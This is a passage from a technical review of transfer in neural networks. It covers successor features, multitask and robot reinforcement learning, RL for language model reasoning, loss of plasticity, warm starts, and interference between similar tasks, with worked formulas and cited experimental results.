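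In the last row, transfer slowed learning. He and colleagues suggest that experience of reaching freely biases the arm towards approaches that the obstacle blocks. Their experiments don't test this, and the actor started from random weights, so any such bias would have to come through the critics. The slowdown is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, the step counts are approximate readings from learning curves, and in another comparison in the same paper, training from scratch on this task took about 1 million steps instead of 1.3 million. The speed-ups on pushing and sliding are much too large for errors of this size to explain. However, the researchers didn't try copying the layer with its weights shuffled, so some of the benefit may come from the scale of the weights, as it did in image networks.

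They also changed the reward for picking and placing so that the arm earned something for approaching the object, grasping it and moving it towards the goal. Without an obstacle, the arm then reached 90% success after about 200,000 steps from scratch, compared with 700,000–750,000 under the original reward. Using the copied layer with the new reward raised the time to 250,000–300,000 steps, so the layer no longer saved time when useful feedback came early and often.

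### When only the reward changes

If two tasks take place in the same world and differ only in what earns a reward, there is a formula for how close they are. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues introduced it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Suppose each step produces a list of measurable features φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

The dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions, stay the same from task to task, and only w changes. The value function then splits into two parts:

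Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The list ψ contains the successor features, the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent can expect to collect under policy π. They don't depend on the weights w, so an agent that has learned them can compute the value of an old policy on a new task by changing w, without acting.

For example, let φ count the parcels and letters that a delivery robot drops off. From the depot, policy A has successor features (4, 1) and policy B has (1, 3). If parcels and letters are worth 1 each, A is worth 5 and B is worth 4. If letters are instead worth 2 each, A is worth 6 and B is worth 7, so the robot should switch to B. The robot can also make this comparison in every state and take the action with the highest value under any old policy. The combined policy is at least as good as each old policy and may be better than all of them.

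How much can the robot lose by reusing an old policy? Suppose φ never has length greater than φ_max, and the source and target tasks have weights w and w′. The rewards for any one step then differ by at most φ_max|w − w′| between the tasks, so the value of any policy differs by at most φ_max|w − w′|/(1 − γ). The source task's best policy may be overrated by this amount, and the target's best policy underrated by the same amount, so the loss is at most

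2φ_max|w − w′|/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and weights 0.1 apart, the loss is at most 2, compared with a largest possible return of about 10. With several source tasks, this limit depends on the one whose weights are closest to the new task's.

The reversed task, w′ = −w, is harder here than in the angle model, where a new readout was enough to learn it. Successor features still give the correct values of the old policies after the reversal, but those policies all pursue what the agent should now avoid, so it still has to find better behaviour. The formula also requires the dynamics to stay the same and φ to include everything the reward depends on, so it doesn't apply when an obstacle appears in a robot arm's way.

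### Reusing a skill without a neural network

An agent can keep its skills separate from its goals by using two policies. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025), a high-level policy picks a tile on a grid, and a low-level policy learns to move there by turning and stepping forward. Both store their value estimates in tables, with a separate entry for each situation. Because the tables have no features to share, any speed-up from earlier training must come from reusing the entries.

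Manenti and Iannelli trained an agent to reach a goal in one room, then moved the goal to another. During retraining, the low-level policy always took its highest-rated action, while the high-level policy could explore. The pretrained agent converged after about 6,816 episodes, 21% fewer than the 8,620 needed by an agent trained from scratch. It also collected more reward by the end.

Pretraining lasted 5,000 episodes, so at this rate it would save time overall only with the third new goal. But the agent had learned the pretraining goal after about 886 episodes. If stopping there had given the same benefit, pretraining and the first new goal would together have taken about 7,700 episodes, fewer than learning the new goal from scratch.

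### A critic's head start can disappear

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues tested whether a critic trained on many robot tasks learns new ones faster. They started from π₀.₅, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one method, π₀.₅ stays frozen and only the critic learns. At each decision, π₀.₅ proposes 32 movements, and the robot makes the one that the critic rates highest.

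The researchers trained a critic on 64 simulated tasks: picking up eight kinds of object, each in eight scenes. They then continued training it on new scenes and new objects, and trained a second critic from random weights on the same new tasks. Each iteration collected 20 episodes per task before updating the critic. The pretrained critic started with a much higher success rate, but the critic that started from random weights caught up within one iteration and then stayed ahead. This happened with both new scenes and new objects, averaged over three runs.

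Korniak and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as a possible reason the pretrained critic fell behind, but they don't test this. Its lead may have been short because the frozen policy already succeeded in about 30% of episodes. With 20 episodes per task, the new critic's first batch of data would probably include around six successes, so earlier training could hardly shorten the wait for successful episodes.

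The same kind of critic did transfer to objects it had never seen without further training. Increasing the number of training tasks from 64 to 144 added bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers, and success at picking up wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, although the larger runs also had 15 rounds of data collection instead of 10. So a critic can be useful on a new task from the start and still give no advantage in learning it.

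Another method also trained the policy, using the critic's ratings. After training on many tasks, the policy succeeded up to 39 percentage points more often than π₀.₅ on unseen objects and up to 58 points more often in unseen scenes. Training on a single task made the robot worse at handling unseen objects. Practising with more objects helped with both new objects and new scenes, but practising with one object in more scenes hardly helped with new objects. In a second collection, whose tasks had less in common, training on up to 64 tasks didn't improve performance on the rest.

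### Learning several tasks together

Joint training on 16 of the robot tasks took 2.9 times fewer gradient steps than training 16 separate critics to a similar success rate. Both approaches used the same number of episodes, so joint training reduced computation but not robot time. Critics trained on a single task had a slightly higher final success rate on average.

Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, compared how much experience an agent needed with and without shared networks. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal in four tasks, each with a longer shortest path than the one before. The tasks shared an actor and a critic in one version, and each had its own networks in the other, so that nothing could transfer. The researchers ran each version 50 times with several rules for choosing which task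 to practise next. Under every rule, the agent learned all four tasks in fewer steps with shared networks, though the paper doesn't give the number of steps.

The choice of rule mattered as well. Practising the easiest task first delayed work on the hardest one, while concentrating on the hardest lost some of the transfer from the others. The best rule, with or without shared networks, chose task i with a probability proportional to

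exp(κgᵢ)

where gᵢ is how far the agent's return falls short of its target and κ sets how strongly the rule favours weak tasks. For two tasks with shortfalls of 0.9 and 0.1, κ = 2 gives them 83% and 17% of the practice.

A network shared between tasks still needs enough practice on each one. Corrado and colleagues trained one agent to control six simulated bodies and compared a new rule for dividing practice among them with other rules. The other rules gave about 30% of the practice to a four-legged body called Ant, and the agent made no progress on it. The new rule gave Ant 40–70% of the practice for the first 50 million steps, and the agent learned to control it.

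### Agents pretrained on 200 tasks

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) compares how two agents adapt to new tasks after joint training. Newt learns a model of its world and plans with it. MR.Q doesn't plan, but its features have to support the critic and also predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end. These extra predictions let the network learn from every step, even when there is no reward.

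Both agents trained for 10 million steps on 200 tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games. The researchers then fine-tuned them separately on each of 28 tasks that they had held out:

| Fine-tuning steps | MR.Q, average score | Newt, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q's lead grew from 0.04 to 0.07 in the first 100,000 steps and then stayed the same. It finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. The comparison didn't include an agent trained from scratch, so it can't show how much time pretraining saved either agent. The low scores at the start also show that the agents learned most of what they needed for the new tasks during fine-tuning.

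It also doesn't show that better features caused MR.Q's lead. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed the part of MR.Q that learns these features, the agent still matched or beat Newt during joint training in all four groups of tasks they tested. Some of MR.Q's advantage may therefore come from the rest of its design.

Meta-learning methods directly train an agent to adapt quickly. Hoppmann and Scholz explain that ordinary training rewards good performance on the source tasks, while meta-learning adjusts the shared starting point according to how well the agent performs on each task after a short period of adaptation. A meta-trained agent can score poorly before adapting and still be a better starting point than an agent trained the ordinary way.

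### When variety helps and when it gets in the way

The most detailed experiment on task variety uses Banyan, a grid world that Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. The agent carries objects around a map and combines or transforms them to make a goal object. It sees the whole map and a description of the goal, but has to discover how to make the object. It receives a reward of 1 for making the goal object and −1 for using up a needed object in the wrong combination, which also ends the episode.

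Three parts of a task can vary independently. The layout sets the walls and the starting positions of objects. The topology is the number of steps in the recipe and which results feed into which later steps. The object assignment determines which objects are used in those steps, so two recipes can have the same topology but different objects. The rules for combining objects never change, so knowledge from one recipe remains true in another.

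Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched to a second set that differed in one of these three respects. They varied the number of layouts, object assignments or topologies in the first set. The second contained 10,000 new layouts or object assignments, or 256 new topologies. Their main measure, the transfer gap, is

success rate at the start of the new set − success rate at the end of the old set

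A gap of zero means the agent does as well on the new tasks as on the old ones. A gap of −0.9 means its success rate is 90 percentage points lower on the new tasks.

The experiments used PPO, which trains the policy directly, and PQN, which learns the value of each action and usually takes the best one. With both methods, more variety in the first set's layouts, object assignments or topologies brought the gap close to zero. More topologies also made the agents better at learning in general, probably because each topology needs its own order of steps, while one order works for every layout and object assignment. After more varied training, PQN's value estimates were more accurate at the switch to the second set, as measured by temporal-difference error. Training on the second set also reduced performance on the first set less when the first set had many topologies, but the numbers of layouts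 and object assignments made no visible difference.

The researchers repeated the test with PPO in a continuous world, where the agent moves objects by bumping into them. With one object assignment in the first set, the gap was about −0.95, so the agent almost always failed after the switch. Variety helped here too, since the gap shrank to about −0.5 with 1,000 assignments, but the agent still lost a large part of its success.

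The transfer gap compares the agent's score with its own earlier score, so it doesn't measure how fast the agent learns. An agent that never learned anything would have a perfect gap of zero. A longer experiment, in which PPO agents trained on ten sets in turn, shows more about later learning. Each set combined n layouts with n topologies, with n up to 256, for a maximum of 65,536 combinations.

Too much variety within each set limited how much the agents gained from each new set. With 16 layouts and 16 topologies per set, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it was 0.79 by the third set and only 0.81 by the tenth, although the agent started each set at about the level it had reached on the one before. The final success rate fell steadily as the number of layouts and topologies per set increased from 16 to 256 each.

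This isn't negative transfer, however, because with 256 layouts and topologies the agents scored slightly higher on the tenth set (0.81) than on the first (about 0.77). They had no earlier training when they began the first set, so their score there is a rough baseline for training from scratch, assuming the sets are equally hard. Earlier training still helped final performance a little, but much less than it did with 16 layouts and topologies, where the gain was 0.25. A better test would train a new agent on the tenth set alone and compare its learning curve with that of the agents trained on the earlier sets.

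Meanwhile, the agents with 256 layouts and topologies kept improving on the first set without practising it again, from 0.77 to about 0.93. After training on all ten sets, they were better at the first tasks than at those they had just finished. Seth and colleagues conclude that the agents kept learning what all the sets had in common but became worse at learning what was particular to each new one. They suggest that features learned early may have shaped all later learning.

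None of the remedies the researchers tried restored the missing progress. The same problem occurred with larger networks, a transformer, replay of tasks from earlier sets, and a training method for preserving plasticity. Giving each set its own readout made the success rate drop to about 0.1 at every switch and eliminated the improvement on the first set. A similar plateau appeared in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics game with randomly generated tasks. The researchers changed one component at a time, so a combination of remedies might still work.

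### Reinforcement learning in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models. The model writes a solution to a problem, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward. The model is the policy, and each token it writes is an action. A model with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof or working code, so in practice this training depends on pretraining.

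In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each problem several times, and each answer counts as good or bad relative to the group's average reward. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, there is nothing to learn from that problem. For a group of G answers, each correct with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

When a model gives eight answers to a problem, the chance that they include both right and wrong ones is 0.08% if each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and 34% if each has a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of a mix falls again once the model gets nearly everything right, so a problem is most useful when the model solves it about half the time.

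How much earlier training helps depends on the text used. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning improves Qwen models more readily than Llama models. Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Llama models further on 200 billion tokens of text, then on 20 billion more, with different kinds of worked reasoning in different versions. High-quality mathematical text improved the later results, though another mathematical collection did not. Adding questions with long worked answers also helped, but could make the model wordy and reinforcement learning unstable. The extra training largely closed the gap with Qwen.

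Reinforcement learning in one subject can serve as earlier training for another. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) introduced Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The model improved easily in mathematics, code and science when it trained on other subjects. In logic, simulation and tables, it needed training on problems from the same subject for a meaningful gain. Cheng and colleagues relate this difference to pretraining, where the first three subjects are common and the others are rare. By this account, reinforcement learning in one subject strengthens abilities the model already has in another, but doesn't create ones it lacks.

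Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, using the same problems with two methods. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other subjects too, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions often made it lose general abilities. The training method can therefore determine whether training on mathematics improves performance in other subjects.

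The two studies disagree about how far the benefit spreads. Guru's results suggest that it does not reach subjects that were rare in pretraining, while Huan and colleagues report wide transfer from mathematics alone. They used different tests, so both could be right about the subjects they covered. Other evidence supports the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Korniak and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning generalised better to new variants of a task, and a 2026 study in which it preserved more of a model's earlier abilities. They saw a similar pattern in their robots. Fine-tuning the whole of π₀.₅ on its own successful episodes improved the tasks it practised but lowered success on unseen objects by 10.6 percentage points, while methods that used a critic did better.

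These comparisons of language models mostly measure accuracy after training. To show that learning mathematics first makes code faster to learn, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on code by reinforcement learning, only one of which had already been trained on mathematics, and count the steps each takes to reach the same score. The copy trained on mathematics might need fewer steps because it starts earning rewards sooner, or because it learns faster once it gets them. Recording how often each copy solves the code problems before training on code begins would help to distinguish these explanations.

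## When does earlier training slow later learning?

Training a network on a source task and then a target task can do three kinds of harm. The network may learn the target task more slowly than a fresh network would. It may learn quickly but end with a worse result, as networks with frozen features do when target data are plentiful. Or learning the target task may destroy what the network learned from the source task, which researchers call interference or catastrophic forgetting. These harms have different causes, and one can occur without the others.

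### Unlearning the opposite answer

The first harm can occur in the two-weight network. Suppose the source task was to output −x, and training on it left a = 1 and b = −1. The target task is to output x, so ab has to rise from −1 to 1. Each weight changes at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error. Because a = −b, both weights shrink towards zero at the same rate. Their product ab rises from −1 to 0 and stops there, because the gradients vanish along with the weights.

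Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, proved that the same thing happens in full two-layer linear networks. The point with zero weights is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. Weights that have learned the reversed task lie exactly on a path that leads into this saddle. In simulations, tiny disturbances pushed the weights off the path and the network eventually learned the new task, but learning slowed badly near the saddle.

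How long the delay lasts depends on the sum of the two weights. Adding their equations gives

τ d(a + b)/dt = (a + b)(s − ab)

so the sum grows exponentially unless it is exactly zero. With a = 1 and s = 1, the time to reach 90% of the target is:

| Starting value of b | a + b | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 3.8τ |
| −0.99 | 0.01 | 6.1τ |
| −0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10.7τ |
| −1 | 0 | Never |

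Training from scratch with both weights at 0.01 takes 5.7τ, so a reversed network can be faster or slower than a fresh one. It is more likely to be slower if the source network also started with small weights. Gradient descent never changes a² − b², so weights that start at 0.012 and −0.008 add up to only 0.00004 after the source task. Reversing the answer then takes 11.6τ, about twice as long as training from scratch. Random batches of data don't help in this network, because the noise in each weight's update is multiplied by the other weight, which preserves a = −b. A disturbance helps only if it acts on the weights directly.

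A new readout avoids the problem. With a = 1 and b = 0, the network reaches 90% in 1.5τ whether the target is positive or negative. Braun and colleagues showed that a single-layer network also avoids the problem. One weight takes 3.0τ to go from −1 to 0.9, compared with 2.3τ from zero.

Braun and colleagues also trained a network on the features of eight living things arranged in a family tree. Swapping two neighbours in the tree, such as the two fish, which amounts to a reversal, slowed learning drastically. When the trained network was given a new set of features with the same tree structure, it learned them no faster than a network starting from random weights of similar size.

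### Warm starts

The second harm can occur even when the source and target data come from the same collection. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a set of pictures until they converged, then continued on the whole set. This is a "warm start", and companies that receive new data every day have an obvious reason to want it to work. The comparison was a fresh network trained on the whole set from the beginning. Some of the accuracies on new pictures, using the optimizer Adam, were:

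| Network | Pictures | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet18 | House numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three layers | House numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The ResNets fitted their training images perfectly with or without earlier training, so the drop in accuracy appeared only on new images. Logistic regression, which has one layer and no poor local minima in its loss, lost almost no accuracy. The accuracies are low for these datasets partly because Ash and Adams used no data augmentation and a constant learning rate.

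When new pictures arrived 1,000 at a time, warm starts saved much training time, but the accuracy gap between warm-started and fresh networks widened as the data grew. Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks became as accurate as fresh ones, but took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so retraining had in effect erased the first round of training.

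The remedy that Ash and Adams propose is to "shrink and perturb" the weights before each new round:

w ← λw + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a network of L layers that replaces negative values with zero and has no biases, shrinking multiplies every score by λ to the power L. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, the scores fall to 22% of their former size. The highest score is still the highest, so the answers survive, but the network is less confident in them. This matters because a converged network gets almost no gradient from pictures it already knows and a large one from new pictures. Lower confidence restores the balance. With this treatment, networks generalised as well as fresh ones and still fitted the training data much faster. Stronger shrinking tended to raise accuracy but lengthened training, so the method trades some of the speed for a better result. The noise would also free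 the two-weight network from its saddle.

Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, found that five to ten epochs of earlier training with Adam were enough to cause the gap, before the network had fitted the first half of the data. Stopping the earlier training early therefore doesn't prevent the gap. It appeared with every optimizer they tried and in very deep and very wide networks, and it grew when the data arrived in more stages or when the stages contained different classes. Moving smoothly from half the data to all of it didn't remove the gap. They had to reset the upper layers to close it, and keeping the remaining pretrained layers then gave no speed advantage.

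Berariu and colleagues suggest that noisy early training helps a network find a broad low region of the loss, where solutions generalise better. They suggest that a pretrained network settles too soon because it already ignores many irrelevant details of the pictures, which makes its gradients less noisy. Making the learning rate ten times larger in the second stage closed much of the gap, but this supports their explanation only indirectly, because a larger learning rate has other effects too.

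### Losing the ability to learn

In a 2023 note, Berariu and colleagues distinguish the warm-start gap from a network's growing inability to fit new data at all. Both are called "loss of plasticity", but they probably have different causes. The standard experiments on the inability to fit new data are in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024).

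In the Continual ImageNet problem, a network learns to distinguish two classes of pictures, then repeats this with a new output layer and two new classes for thousands of tasks. The pairs are random, so later tasks are no harder than early ones. Test accuracy reached 88% in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it had dropped to about the level of a linear network or below at every learning rate shown.

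Another of their problems comes closer to measuring speed. Each task was to recognize MNIST digits with the pixels rearranged in a new way. The network saw each of the 60,000 images only once per task, so its accuracy during that pass depended on how fast it learned. Accuracy rose over the first few tasks, then fell steadily through the rest of the 800, which suggests that earlier training helped at first but later hindered learning.

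The other experiments had a similar pattern. A ResNet18 that was given the CIFAR-100 classes five at a time did better than a freshly trained network until it had about 40 classes, but was 5% less accurate by the end. A simulated ant learning to walk improved for about 3 million time steps, and then its performance collapsed, even though the task stayed the same and the data changed only because the ant's behaviour did.

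Inside these networks, Dohare and colleagues saw three changes that could explain the decline:

- Many hidden units became inactive, as in the VGG16 network that learned more slowly after pretraining on 50 random classes.
- The weights grew, which makes each step proportionally smaller in layers followed by normalisation.
- The features lost rank, meaning that the units' outputs became more alike and varied in fewer independent directions. Fewer patterns of error can then shrink quickly.

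Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces units that contribute little. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. Now and then it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced a unit about once every 200 steps. The method kept accuracy high over 5,000 ImageNet tasks and removed the loss on CIFAR-100.

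### Which causes hold up?

Weight growth is the explanation with the weakest support. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* describes a 2025 experiment in which a deep linear network kept its plasticity while its weights grew steadily. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) compared eight training methods on CIFAR-100 and found the opposite of the expected pattern, with the most inactive units in the networks with the smallest weights (a rank correlation of −0.95). Inactive units get no gradient, so weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, shrinks their weights unopposed.

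Counting inactive units works better but misses units that are active for every input. These pass their weighted sum on unchanged, so they add nothing nonlinear. Robine and colleagues therefore measured how often each unit was active and added an offset to its input, adjusting the offset until the unit was active for about half of the inputs. This raised accuracy above that of continual backpropagation, and on CIFAR-100 above that of a network reset before each stage. It gave the best or joint best score in all six Atari games they tried. Because they changed the activity directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the method needs normalisation and a penalty on large weights to work well.

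Evidence on feature rank is mixed. In the same study, rank separated good methods from bad ones on Continual ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a training term that rewards high feature rank. The term failed on all four problems when used alone, but succeeded on all four when combined with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights).

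Prakash and colleagues propose that the symptoms all reflect one change. Errors along kernel eigenvectors with small eigenvalues shrink slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.69 reduces its part of the error to a thousandth, while an eigenvalue of 0.01 leaves 90% of its part. If most eigenvalues are tiny when a new task begins, the network can't learn it in the limited time available. On Continual ImageNet, the corresponding eigenvalues of the loss's curvature collapsed towards zero over many tasks, and networks with more large eigenvalues later reached higher accuracy. But small eigenvalues are almost the definition of slow learning, so the finding shows where the problem lies without fully explaining what shrinks the eigenvalues.

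Out-of-date optimizer state may also slow later learning. *SingularClip* (2026) notes that Adam's running averages of past gradients may point the wrong way when the task changes.

### Which remedies work?

The results for two popular remedies differ between laboratories, even on problems with the same design:

| Problem | Remedy | Dohare and colleagues | Prakash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
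| Continual ImageNet | L2 penalty | Kept plasticity | Lost plasticity |
| Continual ImageNet | Continual backpropagation | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity |
| Growing CIFAR-100 | L2 penalty | Lost plasticity | Kept plasticity |
| Growing CIFAR-100 | Continual backpropagation | Kept plasticity | Lost plasticity |

Both groups searched over many settings, so the remedies seem to be sensitive to details that neither has identified. Their results for normalisation also differ. Dohare and colleagues found that it made the loss of plasticity worse, while Robine and colleagues kept accuracy high by combining it with an L2 penalty. This difference would make sense if normalisation is harmful mainly because it lets growing weights slow learning, which the penalty prevents.

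*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when one task gradually turns into the next, and suggests blending tasks as a remedy. Blending didn't work for the warm-start gap, which is one more reason to treat the two problems separately.

### Do language models lose plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers of 5 million to 314 million weights on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured the area under its loss curve, which is smaller when the model learns faster.

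Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle. The largest first improved by more than 1.5% and declined much later. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline followed a rough law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights outside the token embeddings. A model ten times larger lasts about 6.7 times as long. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate the decline to 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. They note that this agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which a 1-billion-weight model fine-tuned less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but the law rests on models less than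 a third as large as the smaller of these.

Three of the smaller models also got worse at learning when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task. The researchers restarted the optimizer for every task, which rules out stale running averages as the cause. None of the usual symptoms matched the decline in every model. In one model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse, and in another, learning got worse without a rise in inactive units.

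These declines are small, and each is relative to the same model after the first cycle. The study has no model trained on Vietnamese from scratch, so a model that has lost some plasticity may still learn Vietnamese much faster than an untrained one.

Stronger weight decay during pretraining may help a model learn later tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. For every model, the best setting for fine-tuning was above the usual 0.1. For one model trained on 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave the lowest loss on ordinary text, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The model with the lowest loss at the end of pretraining can therefore perform worse after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measured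 performance after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the models also learned faster.

### Similar tasks interfere more

Learning a new task quickly can mean forgetting an earlier one. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave the same sequence of tasks to 305 people and 305 small linear networks. In task A, they had to learn where six plants grow on a ring, first in summer and then in winter. The winter position was always the summer position turned by a fixed angle, such as 120°. Task B had six new plants, and its angle was either the same as in task A or different by 30° (Near) or 180° (Far). Both groups then returned to task A, without feedback on the winter positions.

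The networks transferred the old rule to the new plants. Their first winter answers were almost as accurate as before in the Same group, slightly worse in the Near group, and almost completely wrong in the Far group. Accuracy on these first answers measures a head start, but the learning curves also differed. Loss fell quickly from the beginning in the Same and Near groups, while the Far group first went through a plateau like the one in task A.

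The geometry of the task explains why. Each plant's two positions make up four numbers, and two rules that differ by an angle δ produce output patterns separated by δ/2. The separation is 15° for Near, which gives a feature overlap of 0.93, and 90° for Far, which gives an overlap of zero. The Far overlap is zero because the winter answers reverse while the summer answers stay the same, and the two effects cancel. Since the plants are new, only the readout can carry over. A Near network already has a useful readout and needs to learn only the weights from each new plant, while a Far network has to build both layers from small values.

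When the networks returned to task A, the far networks now did better. Near networks applied task B's rule to the old plants because learning task B had overwritten the readout that both tasks used. Far networks had stored task B in separate directions, so they went back to the correct rule.

People showed the same pattern, but less strongly. When they switched to task B, accuracy fell by about 0.24 more in the Far group than in the Same group, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the largest possible error. Near participants were also more likely than Far participants to use the wrong rule when they returned to task A.

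However, just under half of the Near group, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", carried the new rule back to task A. The rest, the "splitters", returned to the old rule. Lumpers lost only 0.06 in accuracy at the switch to task B, compared with 0.21 for splitters, and were better at applying the rule to a plant whose winter position they had never seen. Splitters were better at remembering individual summer positions and which plants had come first, so lumpers weren't simply paying more attention.

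Networks with small initial weights, which learn features, behaved like lumpers, and lazy networks with large initial weights behaved like splitters. The study didn't record brain activity, so the match is only in behaviour. It is also unclear whether someone who lumps in this task would lump in another. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference in both brains and networks when tasks were similar but not identical.

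Similar tasks don't always interfere more. Braun and colleagues showed that when two tasks use the same inputs, a linear network's loss on the old task depends only on how far apart the two sets of answers are. In the angle model, this loss equals the old readout's starting error on the new task, so it is largest for reversed tasks. Holton and colleagues used new plants in task B, so the two tasks' correct answers never contradicted each other and all the interference came through the shared readout. Networks with nonlinear units usually forgot more than the linear formula predicts.

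### Speed-ups without a lasting gain

Researchers once generally expected pretraining on a large dataset to improve the final result as well as speed up training. He, Girshick and Dollár challenged this in 2018, when their object detectors trained from scratch caught up with detectors pretrained on ImageNet. Ash and Adams then found cases where the pretrained network ended up performing worse than one trained from scratch, though they saw this as compatible with the benefits of pretraining when target data are scarce. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the gain in speed can disappear too.

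Later work suggests that the 2018 result may depend on how the ImageNet network was pretrained. If weight decay during pretraining changes how well a language model fine-tunes, the settings of the original ImageNet run may also have affected the detectors' final accuracy. Testing this would require pretraining several ImageNet networks with different settings and fine-tuning each for detection until its accuracy stopped improving.

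## What does transfer reveal about how networks generalise?

Warm-started networks train faster than randomly initialised ones but do worse on new pictures. This is puzzling because fast transfer and good generalisation seem to have the same cause. A gradient step that corrects one answer also changes the network's answers to other inputs, by amounts that depend on the network's features. These changes let the network generalise within a task, and when its features are reused on another task, they determine how many errors each step corrects there.

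### One correction, many answers

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the task is to output the first number. In an untrained linear network, the tangent kernel for two inputs is their inner product. The inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero, so correcting the network's output for the first pair doesn't change its output for the second, even though the right answer for both is 1.

Now suppose training strengthens the feature for the first number, so that it has three times the weight in the kernel. The kernel is then 4 between (1, 1) and itself, and 2 between (1, 1) and (1, −1). A step that raises the output for (1, 1) by 0.1 also raises the output for (1, −1) by 0.05, so the network has begun to generalise from the first input to the second.

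Half of each correction will carry over on later tasks too, whether or not it should:

| Later task, new readout | Answer for (1, 1) | Answer for (1, −1) | Effect of the carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the first number | 1 | 1 | Helps |
| Output the first number with its sign reversed | −1 | −1 | Helps |
| Output the second number | 1 | −1 | Harms |

If the network trains on both inputs, it learns the first two tasks three times as fast as an untrained network at the same learning rate, but it learns the last task no faster. If it trains only on (1, 1), its output for (1, −1) moves in the wrong direction on the last task, whereas an untrained network's output would not change.

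### Why speed and generalisation come apart

The shared cause doesn't make speed and generalisation rise together. Take a network whose kernel stays fixed and whose output starts at zero. If it trains until its errors vanish, its answer for a new input x′ is

f(x′) = k(x′)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the correct training answers, K is the table of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x′) lists the values between x′ and each training input. Multiplying every kernel value by ten makes training ten times as fast, but the tens cancel in this formula, so the final answers are the same. The overall size of the kernel affects only speed. The relative sizes of its values affect both speed and generalisation.

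Earlier training can therefore speed up later learning without teaching the network anything general. Both a larger readout and pretraining on random labels can do this.

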